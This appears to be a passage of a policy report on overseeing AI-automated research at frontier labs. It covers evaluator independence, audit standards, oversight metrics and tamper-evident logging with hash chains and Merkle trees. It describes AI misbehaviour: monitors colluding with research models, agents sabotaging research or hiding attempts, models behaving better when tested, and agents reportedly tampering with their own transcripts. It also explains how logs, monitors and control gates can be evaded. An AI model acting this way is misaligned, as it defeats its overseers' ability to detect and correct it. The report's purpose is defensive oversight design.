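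METR's independence is strongest in its funding. It is funded mostly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. However, it does use "significant free tokens" from the companies. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies charge for the use of their models, so free tokens are a form of in-kind support. If the companies stopped supplying them, METR would have to raise more money or do less work.

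Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR used the free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data, so Claude probably helped to process the evidence about its own maker. Ginns and colleagues similarly worry that an automatic monitor of research may share the research model's blind spots, or collude with it, if both come from the same developer. They want a second monitor from a different company. METR could likewise rerun its most important calculations on a rival's model, but Anthropic would be unlikely to let its secrets pass through OpenAI's computers. An open-weight model would avoid that problem because METR could run it on its own machines, but it would be less capable.

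METR had less control over the study's scope. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the question, so nothing suggests that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But Anthropic was able to remove a question that bears on whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

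Anthropic also controlled access, since it could decline individual requests. Brinsa writes that the access still exceeded METR's expectations, and that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR worked from records and conversations, and never asked to try the unreleased models.

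METR disclosed that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is the quiet form of dismissal described earlier. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The review was a sensible precaution, but it would be better if evaluators and companies agreed not to discuss jobs until an assessment was over.

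Even so, METR reported that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold, a finding Anthropic may not have welcomed. This is good evidence that METR says what it thinks, but weaker evidence that the arrangement keeps evaluators independent, because a less stubborn evaluator could have signed the same contract and written a milder report.

The redactions remain the largest gap. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic conceded that they made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds. He may be right about each of them, but the company that benefits from a redaction now also decides whether it is justified. An oversight authority could read the full version and state publicly, in one sentence, whether it agreed that the redactions were justified.

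Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It listed independence among its requirements for evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators makes it harder for one organisation friendly to Anthropic to shape the overall assessment, but Anthropic still appoints them all.

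### What employees may tell an evaluator

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. That limit is valuable, but someone would need to judge OpenAI's real reason for a request.

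METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but problems in the company's other runs are outside its remit.

Apollo's oddest term is that it can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

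Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend. The rule stops Apollo from publishing what may be gossip or an honest mistake. But to get OpenAI's confirmation, Apollo would have to tell the company what it had heard, and the company might then work out who had said it. If Apollo has access to the monitor's records, it can check the story without exposing the engineer.

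Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable.

Talking to evaluators had already become a sensitive subject at OpenAI. On October 9, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

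The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that communicating with METR was part of the job and that the company had objected to how Korbak did it. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Each side could be partly right. A researcher whose job includes briefing an evaluator could still share information that company rules protect, and a company could enforce such a rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether either happened here without seeing the rules, the messages and how the company treated similar cases.

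Whatever the truth about the dismissals, an employee who has read about them has a reason to say less in the next interview. The law gives little reassurance. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators such as METR.

Before the work starts, the contract can name the staff who may speak to the evaluator, list the subjects that remain off limits, and forbid punishment for anything an employee says in good faith within those limits. The company would then have to accept that employees will occasionally say something indiscreet.

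The evaluator should also have the right to return and check whether problems have been fixed. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents up to July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to a related report by Bot Mutiny. OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another assessment of its monitoring, which could establish whether those weaknesses were fixed.

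### Assurance levels and the AEF-1 standard

Two companies can both announce that they have had an audit when one spent a year on it and the other a fortnight. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues propose a scale to tell them apart in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). It has four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** gives limited assurance, from an audit of particular systems over a fixed period.
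- **AAL-2** and the levels above it require deep access for at least several months. Auditors examine the company's governance, security and safety processes as well as its systems, and can interview staff about how things work in practice.
- **AAL-3** demands stronger evidence again.
- **AAL-4** gives very high assurance, from continuous checks that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

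Bodkin and colleagues call this the broadest audit scope they know of, but note that even an audit of this scope doesn't test whether the staff understand their own research.

METR's autumn study resembled an AAL-2 audit in its length and its interviews, but it fell short of one because it examined the speed of research and did not cover most of Anthropic's governance and security. Few companies are likely to reach AAL-4 soon, because that level requires auditors to assume deception, which means they can't rely on records the company selects.

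AEF-1, a voluntary standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, is a checklist that evaluators can use to show that they had a basic level of independence, access and transparency. An overseer can ask for the completed checklist without waiting for a new law.

AEF-1 has two weaknesses. The first is that evaluators helped set the standard themselves, as METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) confirms for METR. They know the work best, but they also have an interest in a standard they can meet. The second, which matters more for automated research, is a gap in the access it requires. Bodkin and colleagues found that AEF-1 covers access to AI systems, data and documentation, but not to the development process, the underlying code or the people who build the systems. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard without learning how a model helped make its successor.

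Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors check that management processes exist, so certification gives an overseer little evidence about whether a particular experiment was safe. Banking has stricter traditions of checking models, but US banking regulators excluded generative AI and AI agents from the 2026 version of their guidance on this because the technology is so new.

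### Too few auditors

Veronica Irwin reported in Transformer in November 2026 that independent AI auditors were having trouble recruiting. METR, for example, lists 27 technical staff on its website. It sent a team of six to Anthropic, and would need 36 people to send a team of that size to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord.

A large AI company should be able to afford evaluators' salaries. Even at $1 million a person, a team of six would cost $6 million a year, or 0.03 percent of the revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion. It is harder to get that money to evaluators without making them dependent on the company, a problem that Gujarat's central pool solved. METR protects its independence by refusing company funding, but then donors have to cover salaries in a market where AI companies are bidding for the same people.

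Strict rules on independence make the shortage of qualified evaluators worse. Many people who understand frontier training learned it at a frontier developer and own shares in that company. An authority could require them to sell their shares, or it could bar them from assessing their former employer but let them assess its competitors. The second option costs the evaluator less, but a shareholder in one company might gain from a harsh report on another. A ban on joining a company soon after assessing it would remove the temptation to be lenient in the hope of a job, but would also put off some recruits.

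Not all of the work needs rare skills, however. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Once a specialist has designed a repeatable test, an ordinary auditor can check that the company ran it, count the missing records and confirm that the company made the repairs it promised. Specialists can then concentrate on interpreting the results.

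An authority could also start with repeat checks before there are enough evaluators for random assignment. It would pick one analysis at random from each published assessment and ask a second organisation to redo it from the same records. Repeating a tenth of a study the size of METR's would take about three person-weeks. The company would have to show some of its secrets to the second organisation, and the first organisation would know that someone might check any part of its work.

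## Listing the records that oversight requires

A second organisation can repeat an analysis only if the company kept the data behind it. Automated research produces far more data than anyone could read, so a demand for "all relevant records" would overwhelm an overseer. An overseer does better to start with the questions it has to answer and request the records needed to answer them.

| Question | Record | Main fields | Who makes it, and how often | Who sees it |
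|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the research does AI do? | Company-wide indicators | Shares of tasks, staff time, spending and computing power, and the method behind each figure | A measurement team, every quarter | The overseer; the public, where the figures give away no secrets |
| What changed between two models? | Experiment and model-lineage records | Parent model, data, code, settings, results, abandoned runs, and the AI systems that helped | Research software, for every run | The overseer, on the company's premises |
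| Who approved it? | Approval records | Decision, approver, evidence, time spent, conditions, AI's part in the decision | The approver, at every sign-off | The overseer and the company's board |
| What went wrong? | Incident records | Event, model, task, how staff found out, damage, likely cause | Whoever finds the problem, within a day | The overseer at once; the public, in summary |
| Did the checks keep pace? | Action logs, read alongside the indicators | Time, agent, model version, command, result, permission used, any check | Software, at every step | The overseer, as samples; investigators, in full |

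No law requires this full set of records, and the intervals are suggestions. A quarterly interval is short enough to catch a rise in automation as fast as Anthropic's in 2026.

### What goes into each record

An action log is a time-stamped record of each step that an AI system or a person takes in the research process. The software that runs the agents should write it, because an agent that writes its own log can leave things out. (The company also has to protect the log against later changes.)

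Agents are in some ways easier to audit than people. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave extensive logs, including the reasoning they write as they work, and that nobody could monitor human staff so continuously. But they warn that a model's written reasoning can be misleading. If an agent writes that it deleted a file to free up space, the log can confirm the deletion, and perhaps that the disk was full, but it can't confirm that this was why the agent deleted the file.

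Single steps are too small a unit for explaining how a model changed. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a larger unit, the contribution: a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It might be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe (the settings and mix of data for training a model). Its purpose and effect define it, so one contribution can include hundreds of agent runs.

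A lineage record lists the contributions that went into a model, the model's parent, and the AI systems that helped build it. Comparing the records of two models shows what changed between them. The record includes the AI systems that helped because a fault in one of them can reach the new model through code it wrote.

Experiment records must include the failures. If a useless change has a 5 percent chance of looking good by luck, an agent that tries twenty such changes has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one that seems to work. A reader who sees only the best result can't tell whether it reflects a real improvement or luck.

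Bodkin and colleagues hold whoever directed the work and accepted the results accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did. They want auditors to check decision records for evidence that someone understood the work at the time. An approval record should therefore state what the approver read and for how long, in addition to carrying a signature. Auditors also need alerts before major approvals and releases, so they can ask questions before it is too late.

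Chan and colleagues list what to record about an incident: what the AI system tried to do, when, on which task, how much freedom it had, how the company found out, and how much damage it did or could have done. Investigators then add why it happened, including whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. Much can depend on which category they choose, as the wiki incident shows, and the judgment may take weeks, so staff should write down the facts first.

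### A record of one change

The following record is invented. An agent has proposed giving Model C more mathematics to practise on during the last stage of its training.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Contribution | C-0412, change to Model C's training recipe |
| Proposed by | Agent 311, running Model B, on a task from Researcher 14 |
| Change | Mathematics up from 20 to 30 percent of practice tasks; conversation down from 50 to 40 percent |
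| Agent's reason | Mathematics scores were still rising when the last run ended |
| Experiments | Six small runs, three with each mix |
| Results | Average mathematics score up from 61 to 64; average honesty score down from 88 to 86 |
| Runs missing from the agent's summary | One at 40 percent mathematics, which the agent stopped early; honesty score 79 |
| Action log | 3,000 steps, March 3, 2:14 to 9:50 a.m. |
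| Automatic review | Found no bugs; flagged the lower honesty score |
| Human review | Researcher 14 read the summary and the new settings, but not the code; 25 minutes |
| AI's part in the decision | Proposed the options and drafted the memo |
| Decision | Researcher 3 approved one medium-sized run, with a repeat of the honesty test |
| Outcome, added March 11 | Honesty score 3 points lower than with the old mix; Researcher 3 rejected the change |

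Researcher 14 would have had to read two steps a second to finish the log in 25 minutes, so the review relied on the agent's summary. Relying on it may be reasonable, since most of the steps were probably trivial, but the summary omitted the most worrying run. An overseer can still find that run because the research software lists every run, whether or not the agent mentions it.

A two-point fall in the honesty score could be due to chance, since each average comes from only three runs. The run that the agent stopped and the later medium-sized run both point in the same direction, which makes chance less likely. The record can't show whether Researcher 14 understood why more mathematics might make a model less honest, so someone would have to ask.

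### Fourteen indicators for the whole company

A company may handle every contribution carefully and still fall behind as the number of contributions grows. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap if staff can't keep up, or narrow it by freeing researchers from routine work and giving them better tools. Chan and colleagues' fourteen metrics are meant to track the gap, along with how much of the research AI does and how fast AI is improving.

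| Metric | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiments** | | |
| AI scores on research tasks | Test models on coding, repeating published work and choosing ideas | Tests are tidier than real research, and the answers may have leaked into the training data |
| AI alone, people alone, and both together | Run randomised trials on the same tasks | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
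| Sabotage drills | Tell a model to subvert research in a sealed copy of the company's systems, and count how often the checks catch it | Drills don't reveal whether models would try it unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | Test models for deception, sabotage and cheating | A model may recognise the test and behave better |
| Computing efficiency | Measure the yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed score | The figure doesn't reveal the cause, or whether the best possible score is rising |
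| **Surveys** | | |
| Staff views on AI's usefulness | Ask regularly, by task and team | People misjudge their own speed |
| AI's part in major decisions | Ask at each sign-off, such as for a training run | Staff may play down how much they relied on AI |
| **Daily operations** | | |
| Staff time | Let software classify what is on researchers' screens | The software misses mental effort and thinking away from the desk |
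| Defects in AI's work | Pick outputs at random and trace their faults, by level of review | Companies define "defect" and "review" differently |
| Subversion incidents | Count real attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Successful hiding lowers the count |
| **Organisation** | | |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Use staff records, by team | Hiring also depends on funding and the job market |
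| Computing by activity | Tag each job on the company's machines | Companies may sort the same work differently |
| Capital share of spending | Divide computing costs by all research spending | Prices and large training runs change it too |
| Permission lists | Record what AI may do with and without human approval | Staff may grant exceptions or approve without looking |

Several of these records are much more useful in pairs. For example, overseers need to compare staff time with the amount of work that AI produces. Suppose that engineers double the share of the day they spend reviewing AI's code, from 10 to 20 percent, while the amount of code grows eightfold, as it did at Anthropic. Each line then gets a quarter as much review time as before, but someone looking only at the time records would think that oversight had improved.

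Capital share is easy to calculate from ordinary accounts. A company that spends $6 billion on computing for research and $4 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 60 percent. A rising share may mean that AI is replacing labour, but it may also mean that computing has become more expensive. If the price of computing rose by half and nothing else changed, the company's share would rise to 69 percent (9 ÷ 13) without any more automation.

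A count of subversion incidents can rise because models behave worse or because the company gets better at catching them. Sabotage drills help distinguish these causes by measuring the share of staged attempts that the checks catch. If the checks catch half of the staged attempts and 20 real ones, a first estimate is about 40 real attempts in total. This assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones, so the estimate could be far too low if a model hides its attempts carefully.

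To trace defects, a company records whether a person reviewed each output, how much AI helped with the review, how serious any fault was, and when someone found it. Chan and colleagues expect this to take more effort than any other oversight metric they recommend to companies. The records can also make review look harmful, because companies tend to check their riskiest changes most carefully, and reviewed work may therefore contain more faults than unreviewed work even if the reviews do a lot of good. Recent work will also look better than older work because people have had less time to find its faults. A fair comparison would match changes of similar risk and count only the faults found within, say, 90 days of each change.

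The survey questions are cheap to ask but hard to interpret, as METR (2026) found with Anthropic's February survey.

### The companies' indicators so far

Both leading companies now publish some of these indicators. Anthropic reports how much of its research AI performs, how well people and software oversee the agents, and how it divides its computing power. It wants its outside evaluators to monitor such figures. IT之家 reported that the computing figures come from a single week in July 2026. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so a small share of computing doesn't necessarily mean little effort on safety.

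OpenAI has shown why an overseer should ask for the whole breakdown of computing power. On August 7, 2026, it put security restrictions on its Astra model after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. But the amount used for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. An overseer who saw only the Astra figure would have thought the restrictions had cut reinforcement learning by more than half.

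OpenAI's other indicators also need careful interpretation. Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power by then. Its success rates for agents exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If agents succeeded at 60 tasks out of 100, failed at 20, and had unclear results on the other 20, the published rate would be 75 percent, but the true rate could be between 60 and 80 percent. A record of the excluded cases would let an overseer work out that range.

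### What Chan and colleagues ask for

Chan and colleagues recommend concentrating on the metrics, or parts of them, that companies and researchers have relatively neglected. They divide the work as follows:

- **Companies** should compare how fast AI is automating safety research and capabilities research, starting with research tests and staff surveys. To track oversight, they should start with AI's part in major decisions, staff time and permission lists, then add subversion incidents and, with the most effort, defects. Researcher numbers, computing by activity and capital share would reveal how much automation has actually happened.
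- **Governments** should set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only totals for the industry. The best candidates are AI's part in major decisions, subversion incidents, computing by activity and capital share.
- **Third parties**, such as non-profit research groups, should estimate computing use and researcher numbers from public sources. They should also build the time-tracking software and design the surveys, so that companies don't each invent their own.

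Industry totals protect companies' secrets only if enough companies contribute. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. A total can also hide a jump in sabotage at one company if sabotage falls at another. A government body therefore needs each company's figures even if it publishes only the total.

Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody knows what value of these metrics would mean that automation had gone too far. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the metrics also lag behind events. They add that AI might take over nearly every task while progress is still limited by one that only people can do, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. These are good reasons not to use any single metric as an alarm. But an overseer with several quarters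 of figures can at least notice if defects are rising while review time falls, and ask the company why.

Companies could also distort their figures, for instance by understating automation to avoid government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest hiring outside organisations to collect the data by a standard method. An overseer could also recalculate a few indicators from the action logs, if people can read enough of them.

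### Two million actions a day

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take 2,000 actions a day, or 2 million actions in total. If a person needs one minute to review each action, reviewing them all would take about 33,000 hours, a day's work for more than 4,000 people. Reviewing a random sample of 0.1 percent, or 2,000 actions, would take about 33 hours, which four or five people could do in a day.

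Anthropic works on a larger scale. It analysed a billion agent decisions from August 2026, or about 32 million a day. Reviewing even a 0.1 percent sample, at one minute per decision, would take 67 people eight hours every day.

A sample of this size is good at finding common problems and very bad at finding rare ones. If n of the day's actions are harmful, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

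| Harmful actions among the 2 million | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent |
| 10 | 1 percent |
| 100 | 10 percent |
| 700 | 50 percent |
| 2,300 | 90 percent |

Reviewers would almost certainly miss a single action that disables a monitor. They can also see a harmful action without recognising it, because sabotage may consist of many steps that each seem harmless. For example, an agent might copy a file in the morning, rename it at noon and train on it in the evening, and a reviewer who sees only the renaming would have no reason to object.

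Reviewers can partly solve this by sampling whole contributions instead of single actions. Bodkin and colleagues calculated how many random audits give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one contribution that its own team doesn't understand. It takes nine audits if a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 22 if one in ten would, and 45 if one in twenty would. The total number of contributions hardly matters as long as it is large, so a company that doubles its output doesn't have to double its audits to keep the same chance. The calculation assumes that failures are independent.

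To catch rare dangers, software has to check everything and select what people read. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitor flags between one and two in every thousand agent activities, and people review only the few with the highest priority. This is a sensible way to find the worst known kinds of behaviour, but it can't show how much the software misses.

Reviewing a small random sample of the unflagged work would help answer that. If reviewers read 50 unflagged transcripts and found nothing wrong, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 6 percent contained a problem they would recognise. They would need about 300 clean transcripts to lower that limit to 1 percent. Nobody should tell the agents or their teams in advance which transcripts the reviewers will pick.

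### How long to keep the records

Text is cheap to store. If each action in the illustration takes up 10 kilobytes, a year of logs comes to about 7.3 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Storage cost is therefore a poor reason to delete action logs after a few weeks, although old versions of large models take up much more room.

Drug safety research has dealt with the same question for decades. In 1978 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules on good laboratory practice, which apply to safety studies in laboratories and animals. The FDA's *Storage and retrieval of records and data* (2002) requires laboratories to keep raw data, documentation, study plans, final reports and most specimens. It also requires each laboratory to put a named person in charge of the archive, admit only authorised staff and index the material so that people can find it quickly.

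A laboratory must generally keep these records for five years after the results go to the FDA or two years after the FDA approves the application, whichever ends sooner. The five-year figure comes from a guide to the rules by the vendor IntuitionLabs. If nobody submits the study, the laboratory must keep the records for two years after the study ends. Laboratories therefore have to keep records of abandoned studies too, and the same should apply to abandoned training runs.

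Those periods would be too short for AI if they started when an experiment finished, because a model's influence continues through its successors. Suppose Model A writes part of the code that trains Model B and goes out of use in 2027, while Model B stays in use until 2032. Investigators may need A's records in 2032 to explain a fault in B. A better rule would require the company to keep lineage, approval and incident records until five years after it stops using the model's last direct successor. The company could keep full action logs for a shorter period, perhaps two years, unless they concern an incident or a major approval. It should also keep the trained models themselves, since they are the closest equivalent to a drug study's specimens and let later investigators repeat tests.

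If a drug-testing laboratory closes, its records pass to the company that sponsored the study, and the laboratory must tell the FDA, according to FindLaw's *Retention of records*. A frontier developer has no sponsor to take over its records, so an oversight authority would have to take them. The contents list in the University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance* indicates that the FDA can also disqualify a testing laboratory and disclose this publicly, a penalty AI companies don't yet face.

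Auditors need to keep records too. Bodkin and colleagues want them to preserve their preparation notes, questions, reports and recordings or minutes of meetings, so that a review board can hear appeals and check the auditors' own work.

### Trade secrets and staff privacy

The most useful records are often the most sensitive. Chan and colleagues rate records of how much computing each activity uses, and of AI's part in major decisions, as highly sensitive because they reveal a company's resources and strategy. A detailed permission list could also help an attacker find weak points. They suggest sharing such records in less detail, or only with a few outside auditors or officials. For example, a company might tell the public that AI can't change its live code without approval, and show an auditor the full list of exceptions.

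Summaries can't always replace redacted material. METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect. Someone outside the company therefore has to read the originals, on the company's own machines and with a log of who opens which file.

Records of agents also contain a lot about people. Software that classifies a researcher's screen will capture private messages and medical appointments. The company can set the software to save only the category, such as "reviewing AI's code", delete the image immediately, and report averages only for teams large enough that nobody can work out one person's hours. Using codes such as "Researcher 14" in routine records protects staff, but an overseer must be able to identify the person when an approval goes wrong.

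Managers could also use the same logs against employees who raise concerns, and staff at OpenAI have had reason to fear this since the October dismissals. A company can record everything its agents do without logging its employees' conversations with evaluators. Its contract with the evaluator should forbid managers from searching the action logs to identify a source.

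## Protecting the records from alteration and omission

Managers who can search a company's action logs can often edit them too. So can an engineer with the right password, or an agent that finds one. A log that only the company controls therefore proves little in the company's favour. If it shows no trouble, a reader can't tell whether nothing went wrong or whether somebody tidied up afterwards. (A log that does show trouble is more convincing, because few people forge evidence against themselves.)

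The company's staff aren't the only ones with a motive, since OpenAI's agents have already tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

A record can fail in three ways. In the invented example of Model C's training recipe, an agent stopped one run early, after an honesty score of 79. The log could mislead an investigator about that run through:

- **Alteration.** Someone later changes the 79 to 87.
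- **Deletion.** Someone removes the run from the log.
- **Omission.** The agent does the run on a machine that the research software doesn't cover, so the log never contains it.

A tamper-evident record lets a reader detect alteration and deletion. It does nothing about omission, which needs separate remedies.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code that serves as the file's fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint in any practical amount of time. SHA-256, a common choice, has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints.

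In a hash chain, each log entry stores the fingerprint of the previous entry. An entry's fingerprint covers its contents and that stored fingerprint, so it depends on every earlier entry.

A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose that each entry records one honesty score. To get its fingerprint, add the score to the previous fingerprint, square the result and keep the last three digits. The first entry has nothing before it, so it starts from zero:

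- Entry 1 records 88. 88² = 7,744, so its fingerprint is 744.
- Entry 2 records 79. (744 + 79)² = 677,329, so its fingerprint is 329.
- Entry 3 records 86. (329 + 86)² = 172,225, so its fingerprint is 225.

Suppose someone now changes the 79 in entry 2 to 87. The fingerprint of entry 2 becomes 561, because (744 + 87)² = 690,561. But entry 3 still stores 329, and anyone who recalculates the chain will notice that the two don't match.

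The forger can fix this by going on to entry 3, replacing the stored 329 with 561 and recalculating:

| | Original | Entry 2 altered | Whole chain rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in entry 2 | 79 | 87 | 87 |
| Fingerprint of entry 2 | 329 | 561 | 561 |
| Fingerprint that entry 3 stores | 329 | 329 (mismatch) | 561 |
| Fingerprint of entry 3 | 225 | 225 | 609 |

The rebuilt chain is consistent, so nothing inside it reveals the forgery. A developer could forge a real log the same way. In a year, 1,000 busy agents might produce 7.3 terabytes of logs, which a computer that processes 200 megabytes a second could rebuild in about ten hours.

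What stops the developer is a fingerprint that somebody else already holds. If the company had sent the number 225 to an overseer on the evening of the run, the overseer could compare it with the rebuilt chain, which ends in 609, and would know that someone had changed the log. (In the toy version a forger could look for other records that also lead to 225, since there are only 1,000 possible fingerprints. A real hash function rules this out.)

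The same comparison detects deletions. If someone removes entry 2, the fingerprint stored in entry 3 will not match any remaining entry. Removing the latest entry causes no such mismatch, so that deletion can be detected only with the fingerprint held outside.

The company can still rewrite whatever it has logged since it last sent a fingerprint. With 2 million actions a day, a daily fingerprint leaves up to 2 million entries open to change, and an hourly one about 83,000. Sending fingerprints often takes almost no bandwidth, because a SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes. If several outsiders receive fingerprints, they should compare them. Otherwise, the company could keep two versions of the log and show each to a different overseer.

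A fingerprint also reveals very little about the record behind it, as long as the company adds a long random number to each record before fingerprinting it. Without that number, if a record contained only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, an outsider could calculate all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a design that records every decision by a person or a model in the same hash-chained log and in the same format, so an engineer who overrides a safeguard leaves the same kind of trace as an agent. The control system uses fingerprints of the content and doesn't have to store the content. This protects secrets, but investigators must then rely on whoever stores the content, and if the company has destroyed a file, its fingerprint proves only that the file once existed.

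### Checking one record among a million

In August 2026, Anthropic's agents made about 1.3 million decisions an hour. Suppose an overseer receives a fingerprint every hour and wants to check one record from the middle of the hour. With a hash chain, the overseer would need data from every later entry up to the next fingerprint, more than half a million entries at that rate.

A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, makes this much quicker. The company takes the fingerprint of every record, joins the fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, and repeats until only one is left. This last fingerprint is the root, and the company sends it to the overseer. With four records, the tree looks like this:

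> Records A, B, C and D → fingerprints a, b, c and d → fingerprints of the pairs, ab and cd → fingerprint of ab and cd together, the root

The company can prove that record C is in the tree without showing the overseer records A, B or D. It hands over C and the fingerprints d and ab. The overseer calculates C's fingerprint, c, combines it with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and checks that the result equals the root.

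The proof needs one fingerprint from each round of pairing. Each round halves the number of fingerprints remaining, so about a million records (2²⁰) need 20, which take up 640 bytes in total. Doubling the number of records adds one more, so the billion decisions that Anthropic analysed from August would need 30. Browsers such as Chrome already rely on public logs of this kind to expose fraudulent website certificates.

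An overseer should receive the root before choosing which records to inspect, so that the company can't prepare those records specially. A request for about 300 randomly chosen records would probably expose a company that had destroyed 1 percent of its records.

### What never reached the log

Hash chains and Merkle trees don't detect events that nobody logged. If an agent runs an experiment on an unmonitored machine, the log will still pass every check because nobody has changed it. These methods also don't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it.

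Omissions can be accidents. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) describes a real software pipeline in which AI agents improved their own written rules and people approved the changes. Some of the automatic checks that decide whether to accept a piece of work failed silently. The recurring causes were mundane: inputs with more than one item, stray spaces, and the different ways operating systems mark the end of a line. A logging program could fail for similar reasons without showing an error message. The paper recommends an independent tester who didn't write the checks.

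The best protection is to route all of an agent's actions through a single point and record them there. In the *Falsifiable Release Gates* design, a model sends each request to a control program, which issues a pass for that specific action if it approves. The tools that carry out actions reject any request without a matching pass that is still valid. An agent can't take an unlogged action unless it bypasses the control program or finds a tool that doesn't require a pass.

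The agent must not be able to rewrite the gate, either. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues from a formal result that a system can rewrite any safeguard within its reach, and concludes that the gate belongs "physically and administratively outside" the area the system can write to. This is hard at a company where AI writes most of the code, because that code can include the logging software. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) would let an AI system propose a new safeguard but not approve it alone, and would require retesting what the log covers after every change to logging. The paper infers these rules from known cases of tampering and says they still need testing in practice.

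An overseer can also compare the log with the computing power the company used. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The logged runs account for 6.8 million, and the chips were idle or under repair for another 300,000. That leaves 100,000 chip-hours unexplained, enough to run 1,000 chips for four days. The company has to explain the gap, though the reason may be legitimate.

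Comparing the logs with total computing use works only if the total comes from a separate source, such as an electricity meter or the bills of a company that rents out the machines. Even then, the comparison misses small amounts of use. If the meter is accurate to 1 percent, 72,000 chip-hours could go unnoticed within the margin of error, and an agent needs only a moment on an ordinary computer to switch off a monitor. The method is therefore good for finding a secret training run but not a single act of sabotage.

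Spot checks can find smaller gaps. Financial auditors who suspect missing entries start from something outside the books, such as a delivery note, and look for the matching entry. An overseer could likewise pick a dataset or a block of code from a finished model and ask for the log entries that show where it came from. The overseer could also have staff carry out harmless actions on different machines, without warning the logging team, and check whether every action appears in the logs. Gaps tend to occur on one old server or in one team's private tools, so the tests should cover every kind of machine and every route into it.

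Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that any hope of slowing or pausing powerful AI depends on companies sharing information about their AI development, and on tools for verifying that the information is reliable. He compared this to nuclear arms control.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's proposal

In December 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a plan that combines protected records with a way to stop the research. Ginns and colleagues, who wrote it, believe it is the first practical and integrated system for governing recursive self-improvement under human oversight. It would work as follows:

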